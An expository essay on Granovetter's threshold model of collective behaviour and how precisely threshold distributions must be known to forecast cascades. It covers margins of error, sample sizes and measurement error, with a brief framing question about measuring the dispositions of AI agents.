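# How precisely thresholds must be known to predict a cascade: Granovetter's model and the measurement of AI dispositions

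## How the threshold model works, and the riot that one person stops

A threshold model describes mathematically how a group comes to act together. Each member chooses between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, depending on how many others have already joined. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), set out the version that most later work starts from. Granovetter mostly used riots as a vivid example, but he meant the model to cover any such choice, including whether to strike, adopt birth control, or leave a dull lecture.

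The model is simple enough to run by hand, but its results are very sensitive to individual thresholds. In Granovetter's example, changing one person's threshold in a crowd of 100 reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one. This makes it hard to predict riots by studying the people in the crowd.

### Thresholds and where they come from

A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person does. In a crowd of 100, someone with a threshold of 30 stays out while 29 people are rioting and joins when the count reaches 30. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls instigators, act when nobody else has. He assigns a threshold of 100% to people who would not riot under any circumstances. The participation level is the share of the group that has joined so far. A cascade is a chain in which each round of joiners brings in the next.

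Granovetter derives each person's threshold from the costs and benefits of joining. The main cost of rioting is the risk of arrest, which falls as the riot grows because the police can arrest only so many people. For each person, one can plot net benefit (benefits minus costs) against the participation level. The threshold is the level at which this curve first rises above zero. For the imaginary person whose curve Granovetter draws, the threshold is 38%. A radical, who gets a lot out of rioting and has little to lose from an arrest, has a low threshold, while a respectable citizen has a high one or would not join at any level.

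The model uses only each person's threshold, but explaining thresholds through costs and benefits shows that they don't simply measure political conviction. Someone who cares a great deal and fears arrest a great deal can have the same threshold as someone who cares little and fears little. The explanation also shows how the model simplifies game theory, the standard mathematics of interdependent choice, which needs a payoff for every combination of everyone's actions. That becomes unmanageable with large and varied groups, so Granovetter replaces the payoffs with one number per person.

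Granovetter acknowledges that this simplification loses information. A threshold describes what a person would do, so a list of thresholds doesn't show people's values or whether anybody likes the result. His example comes from the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys did not think stealing cars was right, or even much want to do it, but their thresholds were low because hanging back once others had started meant losing status.

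The derivation also requires that a person's net benefit cross zero only once as participation grows. Choosing a restaurant breaks this condition. A nearly empty restaurant on a Saturday night is a bad sign, so more diners make it attractive, but past some point the wait becomes too long and the net benefit drops below zero again. A cautious rioter might likewise join when 50% of the crowd is rioting and leave at 90%, for fear that so large a riot would bring reprisals. The simple model fails for such people, and participation may swing up and down without settling.

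A threshold therefore depends on the situation as much as on the person. In Granovetter's words, it "is not a number that he carries with him from one riot to another". It changes with how dangerous the riot is and how much it engages the person's politics, and it can change during a single riot, for example when a large police force arrives. The model requires only that thresholds stay fixed long enough for the group's behaviour to settle. On Granovetter's account, members of a lynch mob who seem transformed by the moment were already willing to take part if enough others did, and only their behaviour changed.

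An estimate of someone's threshold in one setting is evidence of their threshold in another only to the extent that the costs and benefits in the two settings are alike.

### Two crowds in a square

Granovetter's example has 100 people in a square. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. In the first round the person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and two are enough for the person with threshold 2. Each round adds one rioter, and after the hundredth round everyone is rioting.

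Now suppose someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1. The instigator still breaks the window, but the riot ends with one participant because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

It helps to count, for each participation level, how many people have a threshold at or below it:

| Rioters so far | First crowd: people willing at that level | Second crowd: people willing at that level |
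|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

The two crowds differ in one row, by one person. At every level in the first crowd, the number of willing people is one more than the number already rioting, and that extra person joins next. In the second crowd, there is no extra person at level 1, so no one else joins.

Raising any one threshold in the first crowd from *k* to *k* + 1, not just the threshold of 1, stops the riot at *k* people. The people with thresholds 0 to *k* − 1 join in turn, which makes *k* rioters, but nobody left has a threshold of *k* or lower. Raising the threshold of 50 to 51 stops the riot at 50 people, raising 99 to 100 stops it at 99, and raising the instigator's 0 to 1 prevents it. A one-step increase in one person's threshold can therefore leave anywhere from 0 to 99 people rioting, depending on whose threshold it is.

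Lowering a threshold in this crowd does not change the final size of the riot; only raising one can. If the person with threshold 50 had 49 instead, two people would join together when the count reached 49, and the riot would reach 100 people one round sooner. In the second crowd, raising a bystander's threshold changes nothing, but lowering any one bystander's threshold to 1 would set off the entire riot.

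### The rule for getting past each level

According to *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), a cascade reaches a whole group of N people only if, at every level L from zero to N − 1, more than L people have thresholds of L or lower. The cascade stops at the lowest L where this fails.

The reason is that when L people have joined, all of them have thresholds of L or lower. Each joined when no more than L others had. If only L people in the group have such thresholds, they have all joined already and nobody else will. The condition also holds at any level a cascade skips. If five instigators act at once, the count goes straight from 0 to 5, but all five have thresholds of 0, so at least five people have thresholds at or below 1, 2, 3 and 4.

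The average threshold does not determine how many people riot. Macy and Evtushenko give the extreme case of a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Each person would join as soon as one other person rioted, but nobody has a threshold of zero, so no one starts. Granovetter's first crowd has a much higher average threshold, 49.5, and everyone in it riots.

### The recursion and the 45-degree line

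Granovetter writes F(x) for the threshold distribution, meaning the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) for the participation level after t rounds. Suppose 60% of a crowd has joined by the second round. Then the people rioting in the third round are, by the definition of a threshold, exactly those whose thresholds are 60% or lower. In general:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The model starts at r(0) = 0 and applies F repeatedly until a round brings in nobody new. The equilibrium is the first level the group reaches where F(r) = r.

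There is always one. A short proof appears in the lecture notes *Threshold Models* (2009). F never falls as x rises, because anyone willing at a low level is also willing at a higher one. So if participation has gone up in one round it cannot go down in the next. And since each round that is not the last must add at least one person, a group of n people settles within n rounds. (Granovetter's first crowd takes exactly 100.)

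One can find the equilibrium on a graph, without algebra. The curve F(x) plots the share of people willing to participate at each participation level x, and the 45-degree line marks where the two are equal. A vertical line from the current participation level up to the curve gives the level in the next round. A horizontal line from there to the 45-degree line gives the starting point for the next vertical line. Repeating these two moves draws a staircase between the curve and the 45-degree line, which ends where the curve first comes down to the line. For the first crowd, the curve stays one person above the line all the way up, so the staircase has 100 narrow steps. For the second crowd, the curve touches the line at one rioter, so the staircase ends after one step.

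In the second crowd the curve then rises above the line again and stays above it until everyone is rioting. So F(x) = x has two solutions there, at 1 and at 100, and the crowd gets only the lower one because it starts from nobody. The lecture notes contain a ten-person example that shows how much the starting point can matter. The thresholds are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8, plus one person who will never join. The curve meets the line at 0, 4 and 9. With no instigator, the group left to itself stays at 0. But if five people are somehow expected to take part, seven are willing, then eight, then nine, and there it stays. If the expected number is three, only two are willing, then one, then none. (In this example people may also change their minds and drop out, which Granovetter's basic version does not allow.)

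Current work still starts from the same recursion. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, uses it for very large groups but shows that it is incomplete for a finite crowd assembled at random. The basic recursion assumes that everyone sees everyone else, that people decide in simultaneous rounds, and that a person whose threshold is met always joins.

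### Schelling's earlier models, and the lesson Granovetter drew

Granovetter took the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling, as he says in a footnote. Schelling studied racial segregation in American housing, and his thresholds were for leaving a neighbourhood. In one model in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971), each person prefers a particular neighbourhood but will move away if the ratio of the other colour to their own exceeds a personal limit. Schelling supposes 100 white and 50 Black people, with limits spread evenly from no tolerance to a ratio of two to one. Twenty-five of each could live there together and all be content. But this mixture would attract outsiders who would also be content there, eventually more of one colour than the other. The least tolerant members of the outnumbered group would then leave, making that group smaller still, until the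 neighbourhood was entirely white or entirely Black.

Schelling computed this from a cumulative distribution of tolerances, as Granovetter later did with thresholds. Like Granovetter, he cautioned that his measure depends on context. It is specific to one location, since someone who leaves early may simply have a better alternative. He also found that the sudden shift known as neighbourhood tipping need not happen at the typical person's limit. In an earlier RAND Corporation memorandum, *Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1969) had already found that nothing abrupt need occur at 20%, the figure commonly taken for the tipping point.

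Granovetter's contribution was a change of emphasis. According to the survey *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling mainly looked for all the levels at which a group could settle and found that there are often several, whereas Granovetter asked which level a group reaches when it starts from zero. Asking the question this way shows that a slight change in the group's make-up can greatly change the level it reaches. Granovetter found this with bell-shaped distributions of thresholds as well as with his artificial one.

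Granovetter warned that it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes. He imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as a mob of radicals and writing of the second, "A demented troublemaker broke a window while a group of solid citizens looked ..." although the two crowds are almost identical. Schelling had given much the same warning about inferring motives from segregated neighbourhoods. When only one person riots, an observer learns only that one person had a threshold of zero and nobody had a threshold of one. The other 99 might have been about to join, or might have been people who would never riot.

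The example is just as discouraging for forecasting, which goes from dispositions to outcomes. A disposition is what someone would do in a given situation, whether or not it has occurred. Granovetter acknowledges that thresholds, being dispositions, are hard to measure with confidence before the behaviour happens, and he compares them to demand curves in economics. Nobody observes what a shopper would buy at every conceivable price, yet economists get by, partly because they seldom need the exact curve, only the range over which the predicted price holds. The corresponding question for a crowd is how far off an estimate of F can be before the forecast goes wrong.

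The recursion can also describe a group of AI agents, if they can see what other agents have done and their own actions depend on it. Such agents have thresholds in the same sense as people, and forecasting whether a behaviour will spread among them would require estimating F for that group. This raises the questions of how precisely a forecaster must know F to predict a cascade, and whether anyone can know the dispositions of AI systems that precisely.

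## How much error a forecast can bear

A forecaster has only an estimate of the threshold distribution. Let F be the true distribution, as before, and G(x) the share of the group that the forecaster believes have thresholds of x or lower. Running the recursion on G can predict the right outcome even if G is wrong. How wrong G can be and still give the right outcome depends on how close its curve comes to the 45-degree line.

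The error at level x is the difference between G(x) and F(x). An error of three percentage points at the 20% level means that the forecaster's count of how many people would join once 20% had is off by three in every hundred. The error measures this miscount, not how far off the forecaster was about each person's threshold. Mistaking a threshold of 10 for 11 throws the count off by one person at level 10 alone, while mistaking it for 60 throws the count off by one person at every level from 10 to 59. The error in G as a whole is its largest error at any level, and the margin of a forecast is the largest error in G at which the forecast is certain to hold.

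### Deriving the margin

Take the forecast that participation will get past every level below c, and so reach at least c. Its margin is the least value of G(x) − x over the levels x below c. (In a finite crowd, x runs only over levels where the crowd could stand, which are whole numbers of people.)

To prove this, call that least value m and suppose that G is off by less than m everywhere. Then at each level x below c,

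F(x) > G(x) − m ≥ x

so more people are willing to take part than are already doing so. A group can settle only where F(x) = x, and no level below c satisfies that.

The claim would be false with a larger margin. Suppose the true curve F lies exactly m below G everywhere. Then F(x₀) = x₀ at the level x₀ where G comes closest to the line. Because F never falls as x rises, participation at or below x₀ leads to participation no higher than x₀ in the next round, so it never gets above x₀.

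Now take the opposite forecast, that participation will stay at or below c. Its margin is the greatest value of x − G(x) over the levels x up to c. Call that value m again, and let x₀ be the level where it occurs. If G is off by less than m, then

F(x₀) < G(x₀) + m = x₀

and fewer than x₀ people would take part even with x₀ already doing so. The group starts from zero, and from any level at or below x₀ the next round again leaves it below x₀. It never gets past x₀, and so never past c. This margin is exact too: if the true curve lies slightly more than m above G everywhere, F(x) exceeds x at every level up to c, and participation passes c.

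Predicting a cascade takes more knowledge than predicting that none will happen. To predict a cascade, the forecaster needs good enough estimates at every level on the way up, because a single gap stops the chain. To predict that none will happen, the forecaster only has to identify one level that the group cannot get past, and can be badly wrong about everyone above it. A forecast of a cascade fails only if the forecaster has overestimated how many people are willing at some level, and a forecast of no cascade fails only if the forecaster has underestimated it.

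In Granovetter's riot crowd, the margin is one person at every level. Overestimating the number of people with thresholds at or below any level by even one person would therefore make the forecast of 100 rioters wrong. In the altered crowd, the forecast of one rioter has a margin of zero because the curve touches the line at level 1.

A bigger crowd of the same kind leaves no more room for error. With a million people, one at each threshold, the margin is still one person, now a millionth of the crowd. Fontanari notes that as the crowd grows without limit, the curve for evenly spread thresholds approaches the 45-degree line, so in the limit every participation level from 0 to 100% is a fixed point, a level that the recursion maps to itself.

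### Granovetter's bell-shaped crowds

Granovetter also tried a more natural case than evenly spread thresholds. He gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds (a bell curve) with a mean of 25, and varied only the standard deviation, or spread around the mean. He counted thresholds below zero as zero, so a wider spread brings more instigators. As the standard deviation rises, the equilibrium number of rioters climbs slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. After that it declines towards a limit of 50, because an extremely wide bell curve puts half the crowd below zero and the other half above 100.

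The jump occurs because two of the points where the curve crosses the 45-degree line disappear. For a standard deviation below 12.2, the S-shaped curve crosses the line three times. It starts above the line because of the instigators, drops below it at a low level, climbs back above it, and meets it again near 100. A crowd starting from zero stops at the low crossing. As the spread widens, the low and middle crossings move towards each other until they merge at the critical point, where the curve only touches the line. With any wider spread, the curve stays above the line until the crossing near 100, so the crowd grows until almost everyone has joined.

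At the critical point, the curve meets the line, so F(x) = x, and runs parallel to it, so f(x) = 1, where f is the density of thresholds, which is the slope of F. A slope of one means that each extra rioter makes exactly one more person willing to riot. For a mean threshold of 25, solving both equations gives a standard deviation of 12.22 and a touching point of 6.2 people.

The condition f(x) = 1 also locates the tightest spot when the curve does not touch the line, since a gap stops growing or shrinking where the two run parallel. With a standard deviation of 13, the density reaches one at a participation level of 5.5%, where 6.7% of people are willing to take part. The difference, 1.2 percentage points, is the margin of the forecast that most of the crowd will riot. The same calculation for other spreads gives:

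| Standard deviation | Rioters at equilibrium (of 100) | Level where the forecast is tightest | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 14.8 | 12.7 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 0.34 |
| 12.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 0.03 |
| 13 | 100 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 100 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

Fractions of a person appear because a smooth curve describes a very large population, scaled here to 100. In the first four rows, the forecast is that the riot stays small, at or below the level in the third column. In the last three, the forecast is that at least half the crowd riots.

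A more specific forecast has a smaller margin for error. With a standard deviation of 11, the forecast that no more than seven or eight people will riot still holds with an error of 1.9 points. The forecast that no more than three will riot has a margin of only 0.7 points, because 2.3% of people are willing to riot when 3% are already rioting. Someone who only needs to know whether there will be a large riot can work with a much rougher estimate than someone who needs the number of rioters.

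The margin also shows how far the average threshold could fall before a cascade occurs. Lowering everyone's threshold by d points shifts the whole curve d points to the left, which reduces the greatest gap between line and curve by exactly d. With a standard deviation of 11, a crowd with a mean threshold of 25 settles at two rioters, but almost everyone would riot if the mean were 23.

The middle crossing matters when something outside the model pushes people into the riot, because the outcome then depends on the starting point, as it did in the ten-person example. Dodds (2017), in *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion*, describes this crossing as the critical mass a behaviour needs to sustain itself. With a standard deviation of 11, the critical mass is about 12 people. If rioters can change their minds, a disturbance that briefly draws in ten people fades, while one that draws in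 15 spreads through the crowd. If the extra rioters never leave, they raise the curve at every level, and slightly more than two in 100 are enough to use up the margin of 1.9 points.

### How far the predicted number moves

While the error stays within the margin, the outcome keeps its general character, but the number of rioters still changes. Suppose the true curve lies a small amount s above the estimate. The equilibrium r then satisfies r = G(r) + s. Differentiating both sides with respect to s gives

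dr/ds = 1 / (1 − f(r))

so the equilibrium moves by the shift divided by 1 − f(r).

The formula adds up the people who join in each round. An extra share s of the crowd joins directly, which makes a further f(r) × s willing, who make another f(r)² × s willing, and so on. The total is s × (1 + f(r) + f(r)² + …), which equals s / (1 − f(r)) as long as the slope f(r) is below one. Fontanari gives the same condition for a fixed point to be stable, because a small disturbance shrinks with each round when the slope is below one and grows when it is above one.

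When thresholds in Granovetter's model are normally distributed, the multiplier is 1.6 at a standard deviation of 11, 3.6 at 12, and 11 at 12.2. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in G therefore moves the predicted riot by about 0.16 people at a standard deviation of 11. At 12.2 it moves the prediction by more than ten times the error, provided the error is small enough to leave the crowd below the jump. At the critical point the slope reaches one, so the multiplier's denominator is zero and the multiplier has no limit. Each extra rioter then recruits one more on average, so successive rounds of recruitment do not shrink.

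This formula describes only very small shifts, because the slope itself changes as the equilibrium moves. Close to the critical point a better approximation treats the gap between line and curve as a parabola. If the greatest gap is m, at level x₀, and f′(x₀) is the rate at which the density is rising there, the equilibrium lies at about

r ≈ x₀ − √(2m / f′(x₀))

With a standard deviation of 12.2 this gives 5.5, which matches the exact value. Because of the square root, the equilibrium moves faster as m shrinks. It reaches x₀ when m is zero, and below zero there is no equilibrium nearby. At this standard deviation, an upward error of about 0.03 points, or three to four people in every 10,000, is enough to change the forecast from five or six rioters in 100 to nearly all of them.

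The pattern does not depend on the bell curve. In a follow-up paper, Bianca Ishikawa and Fontanari studied movements that begin with an organised block of committed activists, while everyone else's thresholds follow a symmetric hump centred on 50%. Participation settles at 16.7% if 10% of the population is committed, and at about 22% if 11% is. Once the committed share passes one ninth (11.1%), everybody joins. They show that the same square-root law holds at any critical point of this kind. A forecaster can therefore use the estimate itself to tell when a prediction is fragile, because the slope at the predicted equilibrium will be close to one.

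Above the critical point, the forecast is most sensitive to error where the curve only just clears the diagonal. With a standard deviation of 13, this happens at 5.5% participation, which the crowd must pass before the riot can reach its final size. The slope at the final equilibrium doesn't reveal this sensitivity. It is practically zero, so a small error hardly changes the predicted size of the riot once the crowd has passed 5.5%.

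### From margins to survey sizes

If a forecaster could ask a random sample of people for their thresholds, and every answer were exact, how many people would the sample need? A standard result in statistics, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, bounds the chance that a sample's cumulative curve strays far from the population's. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, traces it to a 1956 paper and credits Massart with finding the best possible constant in 1990. For n independent random draws, the probability that the two curves differ by more than ε at any point is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for n gives

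n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and n is about 1.84 divided by ε². With ε equal to the margin, the bell-shaped crowd requires a sample of about 1,100 people if its standard deviation is 15 and about 13,000 if it is 13. Halving the margin quadruples the sample, so the requirement grows fast near the critical point, reaching about 157,000 people for a standard deviation of 12 and 16 million for 12.2. Far from the critical point, about 115 people are enough for a standard deviation of 5 and 170 for one of 20.

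The samples come from a large population with the given distribution, such as a city from which crowds form. If the population were only 100 people in a square, the forecaster would ask everyone. A particular crowd will also differ by chance from the city it comes from, which is a separate source of error.

Someone who surveys that many people will probably reach the right forecast but may not be able to show that it is right. They do not know the margin beforehand and must estimate it from the sample's curve, which may understate it by as much as ε. To be confident that the measured margin will exceed ε, they need ε to be half the true margin, which requires surveying four times as many people, about 53,000 if the standard deviation is 13 and 4,400 if it is 15.

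However, the inequality requires a larger sample than a forecast needs. It guards against errors in both directions, while only one direction can spoil a given forecast. Reeve proves that the one-sided version holds at every level of risk, and using it reduces the required sample from 13,000 to about 10,700. The inequality also allows for the worst place on the curve, where half the population is on each side and a sample's share varies most from one survey to the next. In the crowd with a standard deviation of 13, only 6.7% of people are willing at the tight spot, and sampled shares vary about half as much there. Reeve's main theorem adapts the bound to the relevant stretch of the curve. Applied to the levels up to the tight spot, it cuts the required sample to roughly a quarter of the one-sided figure.

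Forecasts that no cascade will occur allow the largest reduction in sample size, because they depend on a single level. With a standard deviation of 11, the forecaster could ask each person only whether they would join if 7.3% of the crowd had. About 5.4% would say yes. With a sample of roughly 380, the risk that more than 7.3% say yes is below one in 20, whereas the general formula gives a sample of 5,000. A cascade forecast has to hold at every level, so checking one level gives only a lower limit on the sample size. With a standard deviation of 13, the tightest level alone requires about 1,200 people, and the sample needed for the whole forecast is somewhere between that and 13,000.

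All these figures assume that the surveyor measures each sampled threshold perfectly. A larger sample reduces the chance error from sampling, but it doesn't correct a systematic error in people's answers. If everyone understates their threshold by two points, the estimated thresholds will be two points too low even with 16 million answers.

### Most distributions are not near a critical point

Granovetter treated stability as something to work out for each distribution of thresholds. He described the evenly spread distribution, in which a riot of 100 can become a riot of one, and the normal distribution near its critical standard deviation as having highly unstable equilibria, but he did not claim that all threshold models are hypersensitive. He suggested that where equilibria are highly stable, even an imperfect statistical prediction of people's thresholds might forecast the outcome well.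 He also suggested that some riots may persist through events that should have changed many people's thresholds because the distribution was unusually resistant to change from the start.

The crowds with bell-shaped threshold distributions support his claim. For standard deviations from 5 to 20, the margin is below one percentage point only between about 11.6 and 12.9, so a forecaster whose estimate is accurate to within one point would get the outcome right in the rest of that range. If the estimate is accurate only to within four points, the forecast could be wrong between about 9.7 and 15, roughly a third of the range. So whether a distribution counts as near a critical point depends on the precision of the estimate as well as on the distribution.

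Some groups have no critical point. *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (Gordon, Nadal and colleagues, 2007) analyses a general model in which each person has a fixed willingness to buy or join, plus an added willingness that rises with the share who already have. Whether two stable equilibria are possible depends on the strength of social influence divided by the standard deviation of people's own preferences. Below a critical value of this ratio, there is only one equilibrium, and it changes smoothly with the price. Above it, some prices allow two stable equilibria and others still allow only one. The paper proves this for a wide class of single-peaked distributions.

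In terms of thresholds, their condition for a single equilibrium is that the density never exceeds one, so that the curve is nowhere steeper than the line. For a normal distribution, this requires a standard deviation of at least 40 percentage points. That spread is so wide that, with a mean of 25, about 27% of the crowd would riot unprompted and 3% would never riot. The result therefore covers only groups in which personal differences matter a great deal and other people's choices matter fairly little.

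A more ordinary reason for stability is that many people's choices do not depend on the crowd at all. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, object that with the usual bell-shaped thresholds the model unrealistically predicts that either nobody or everybody will act. They divide the population into people who will certainly act, people who never will, and a contingent group to whom the thresholds apply. If a is the certain share and k the contingent share, the recursion becomes

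r(t + 1) = a + k × F(r(t))

and the slope of the new curve is k times the old one. For a standard deviation of 13 the old curve has a maximum slope of about 3.1. If fewer than a third of the population are contingent, the new slope stays below one everywhere, the curve crosses the line once, and no critical point can occur whatever the number of committed activists. Before measuring anyone's threshold precisely, then, it is worth finding out how many people have one that matters.

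Tipping points can also disappear in simulations on networks, where people respond only to their neighbours. Karampourniotis, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators*, assigned thresholds averaging 50% to the members of artificial networks and of real friendship networks from a high school and Facebook, then added initiators one at a time. On the artificial networks, participation jumped at a critical number of initiators when thresholds were nearly alike, but rose smoothly when they varied widely.

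The same contrast appears in materials. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026), a review still awaiting peer review, compares Granovetter's model with a bundle of fibres under load. Each fibre breaks at its own threshold and passes its load to the others. If the fibres are alike, the bundle collapses abruptly when the first few break. If their strengths vary widely, damage can build up gradually with no single catastrophic load. The review also separates abruptness from critical sensitivity, and the distinction applies to crowds too. In a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve, almost nobody riots if the standard deviation is 5 and almost everybody does if it is 20. The difference between these outcomes is abrupt, yet an error of ten points would not change either forecast.

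None of this shows how often real groups are near a critical point. There is no neutral way to count distributions, and a group's distribution can drift. Suppose a crowd's thresholds have a standard deviation of 11 and a mean that falls from 30 by one point a month, perhaps because a grievance is growing. The crowd reaches its tipping point after about seven months, when the mean is 23.1. The margin starts at 6.9 points, shrinks by one point a month until then, and grows at the same rate afterward. A forecaster whose estimate is good to two points could say correctly for almost five months that no large riot would break out yet, and from the ninth month that one would. In the four months between, the forecaster could not tell which was true. The forecaster could have predicted the eventual riot from the trend, but could have dated it only to within about two months either way.

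## Errors in individual thresholds, and randomness in individual behaviour

Even a survey of an entire population gives the wrong curve if it measures each person's threshold imprecisely. Unbiased errors, which make readings too high as often as too low, cancel out in the average threshold. But a forecast depends on how many people have thresholds below each level, and the errors still distort those counts.

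### Unbiased errors widen the distribution

Take the bell-shaped crowd with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 11, in which about two people in 100 end up rioting. Suppose a questionnaire measures each person's threshold with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 6 points, so that about two readings in three fall within 6 points of the truth. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so the readings have a standard deviation of

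√(11² + 6²) ≈ 12.5

The readings still average 25, but their spread is now above the critical point of 12.2. A forecaster who runs the recursion on them will predict that almost everybody riots. An error of √(12.22² − 11²), or about 5.3 points, is enough to change the forecast.

The errors move people in both directions, but there are more people to move down than up. The forecast's margin is smallest at a participation level of 7.3%. Out of 10,000 people, about 540 have thresholds at or below that level. The errors put about 140 of them above it and about 390 of the other 9,460 at or below it. The estimate is therefore 790 people, or 7.9% of the crowd, when the true share is 5.4%. That error of 2.5 points exceeds the forecast's margin of 1.9 points.

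At levels above the average threshold the effect reverses, and the estimate is too low. In crowds with a mean of 25, however, the riot either stalls at a low level or doesn't stall at all, so imprecise readings cause false alarms but don't hide riots that would happen. It takes an error of about 11 points to cause a false alarm if the true standard deviation is 5, but only 2.3 points if it is 12.

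As with a systematic error, questioning more people doesn't help. The estimate can also look robust when it isn't. With errors of 6 points, the false forecast has a margin of about half a point, which should make the forecaster cautious. With errors of 10 points, the readings have a standard deviation of 14.9 and the margin is 3.9 points, which looks safe, but the forecast is just as wrong.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate people's exposure to radiation or chemicals. They call it classical error, and *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* describes how it makes measured exposures vary more than true ones. A common measure of an instrument's quality is the reliability ratio, which *Measurement error in time-series analysis* defines as the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the observed ones. The questionnaire's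 ratio is 121/157, or 0.77, but the forecast for this crowd would need a ratio above 0.81.

### Correcting for an error of known size

A forecaster who knows the variance of the errors can subtract it from the variance of the readings to get the variance of the true thresholds. Here that is 157 − 36 = 121, so the true standard deviation is 11.

One way to estimate the size of the error is to question some people twice. If the two errors are independent, the difference between a person's two answers has twice the variance of a single error. According to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, nutrition researchers usually rely on repeated measurements from a subsample of their participants. If they also suspect a systematic error, they need a different instrument to compare with, because repeating a questionnaire that scores everyone two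 points too low would not reveal the error.

*Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* describes the limits of such corrections for studies that link exposure to disease. Knowing the distribution of the errors removes the bias from the overall result, but it doesn't recover any individual's true value, and the corrected estimate varies more from sample to sample. In the example, the sample must be only modestly larger to make up for this. Suppose the forecaster already knows that thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. With exact readings, a sample of about 100 people keeps the risk of a false alarm below one in 20. With 6-point errors, it takes about 130 people, each questioned twice.

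Overcorrecting for measurement error can also make the forecast wrong. In a crowd whose true standard deviation is 13, almost everyone riots, and the questionnaire's readings have a standard deviation of 14.3. If the forecaster believes that the errors have a standard deviation of 7.5 points when it is 6, the corrected figure falls just below 12.2, and the forecast misses the riot.

Subtracting variances is enough here only because the forecaster knows the shape of the distribution. Otherwise, the forecaster would have to reconstruct the lower tail, which determines whether the riot gets going, from readings blurred by measurement error.

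### Predicted thresholds are too bunched

A forecaster who can't question everyone might predict thresholds from other information. Granovetter suggested inferring villagers' thresholds from the order in which they adopted an innovation, then using regression to relate those thresholds to background characteristics, attitudes and social position. The regression could then predict thresholds in villages that the innovation had not yet reached. He warned that the predicted distribution might differ significantly from the true one if R², the share of the variation in thresholds that the regression explains, was much below one.

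The distribution of predicted thresholds is narrower than the true one. Each true threshold is the prediction plus a residual. In a standard regression the two are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the true thresholds. The predictions account for only a share R² of that variance, so their standard deviation is the true standard deviation multiplied by √R².

Suppose thresholds have a mean of 25 and a true standard deviation of 15, so that almost everyone would riot. A regression with an R² of 0.5 gives predicted thresholds with a standard deviation of 10.6, which lead to a forecast of about one rioter in 100. The forecast is too low mainly because the regression predicts the same threshold for everyone with the same characteristics, so it misses most of the unusual people who start riots. About 4.8% of this crowd have a true threshold of zero or lower, but only 0.9%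 have a predicted threshold that low.

If the true standard deviation is 15, the forecast shows the riot only when 15 × √R² exceeds 12.2, which requires an R² of at least about 0.66. The required R² is 0.88 if the true standard deviation is 13 and 0.37 if it is 20. Granovetter reports that when David Dozier tried the method on Korean villages, the forecasts were good only when the regression explained more than half the variance.

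Exposure studies have an equivalent called Berkson error. According to *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, it arises when every member of a group is assigned the same value, usually the group's average. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* gives the example of islands contaminated after a nuclear accident, where measurements could establish the average dose on each island but the islanders' own doses vary around it.

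Bunching can also occur when the forecaster has questioned everybody. If someone's reading is very low, error is probably part of the reason, so the best guess for that person's threshold is closer to the average. Empirical Bayes estimation, a standard method, moves each reading towards the mean in proportion to its unreliability. With a reliability of 0.77, a reading of 5 in a crowd with a mean of 25 becomes a best guess of about 9.6. These guesses are sensible for each person, but they vary less across the crowd than the true thresholds do.

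*Posterior Average Effects* (2019), whose main example is estimating the effects of individual teachers, expresses both biases in terms of reliability. If the true variance is s² and the reliability is ρ, raw estimates have variance s²/ρ and adjusted ones ρs². The table applies these formulas to two crowds with a mean threshold of 25, measured by a questionnaire with 6-point errors.

| | Crowd that stays calm | Crowd that riots |
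|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation | 11 | 13 |
| Standard deviation of raw readings | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| Forecast from raw readings | Riot (wrong) | Riot (right) |
| Standard deviation of best guesses | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| Forecast from best guesses | No riot (right) | No riot (wrong) |

The same answers thus lead to opposite forecasts, depending on how the forecaster processes them. The forecaster can correct the bunching by giving each person a range of likely thresholds instead of a single best guess, and averaging these ranges over the crowd. For a bell curve, the spread within the ranges has variance (1 − ρ)s², and adding it to the ρs² between people restores the full variance s². But this again requires knowing ρ, and therefore the size of the errors.

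### Macy and Evtushenko's noisy crowds

People may also be inconsistent. Someone may join a riot at 20% participation on one occasion and stay out at the same level on another, for reasons that nobody could have measured. Most threshold models leave out this behavioural noise. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026), for example, draws each person's threshold at random but then keeps it fixed, and nobody who joins ever leaves. Granovetter and Roland Soong defended the simplification in 1983, arguing that random models of diffusion are notoriously hard to solve.

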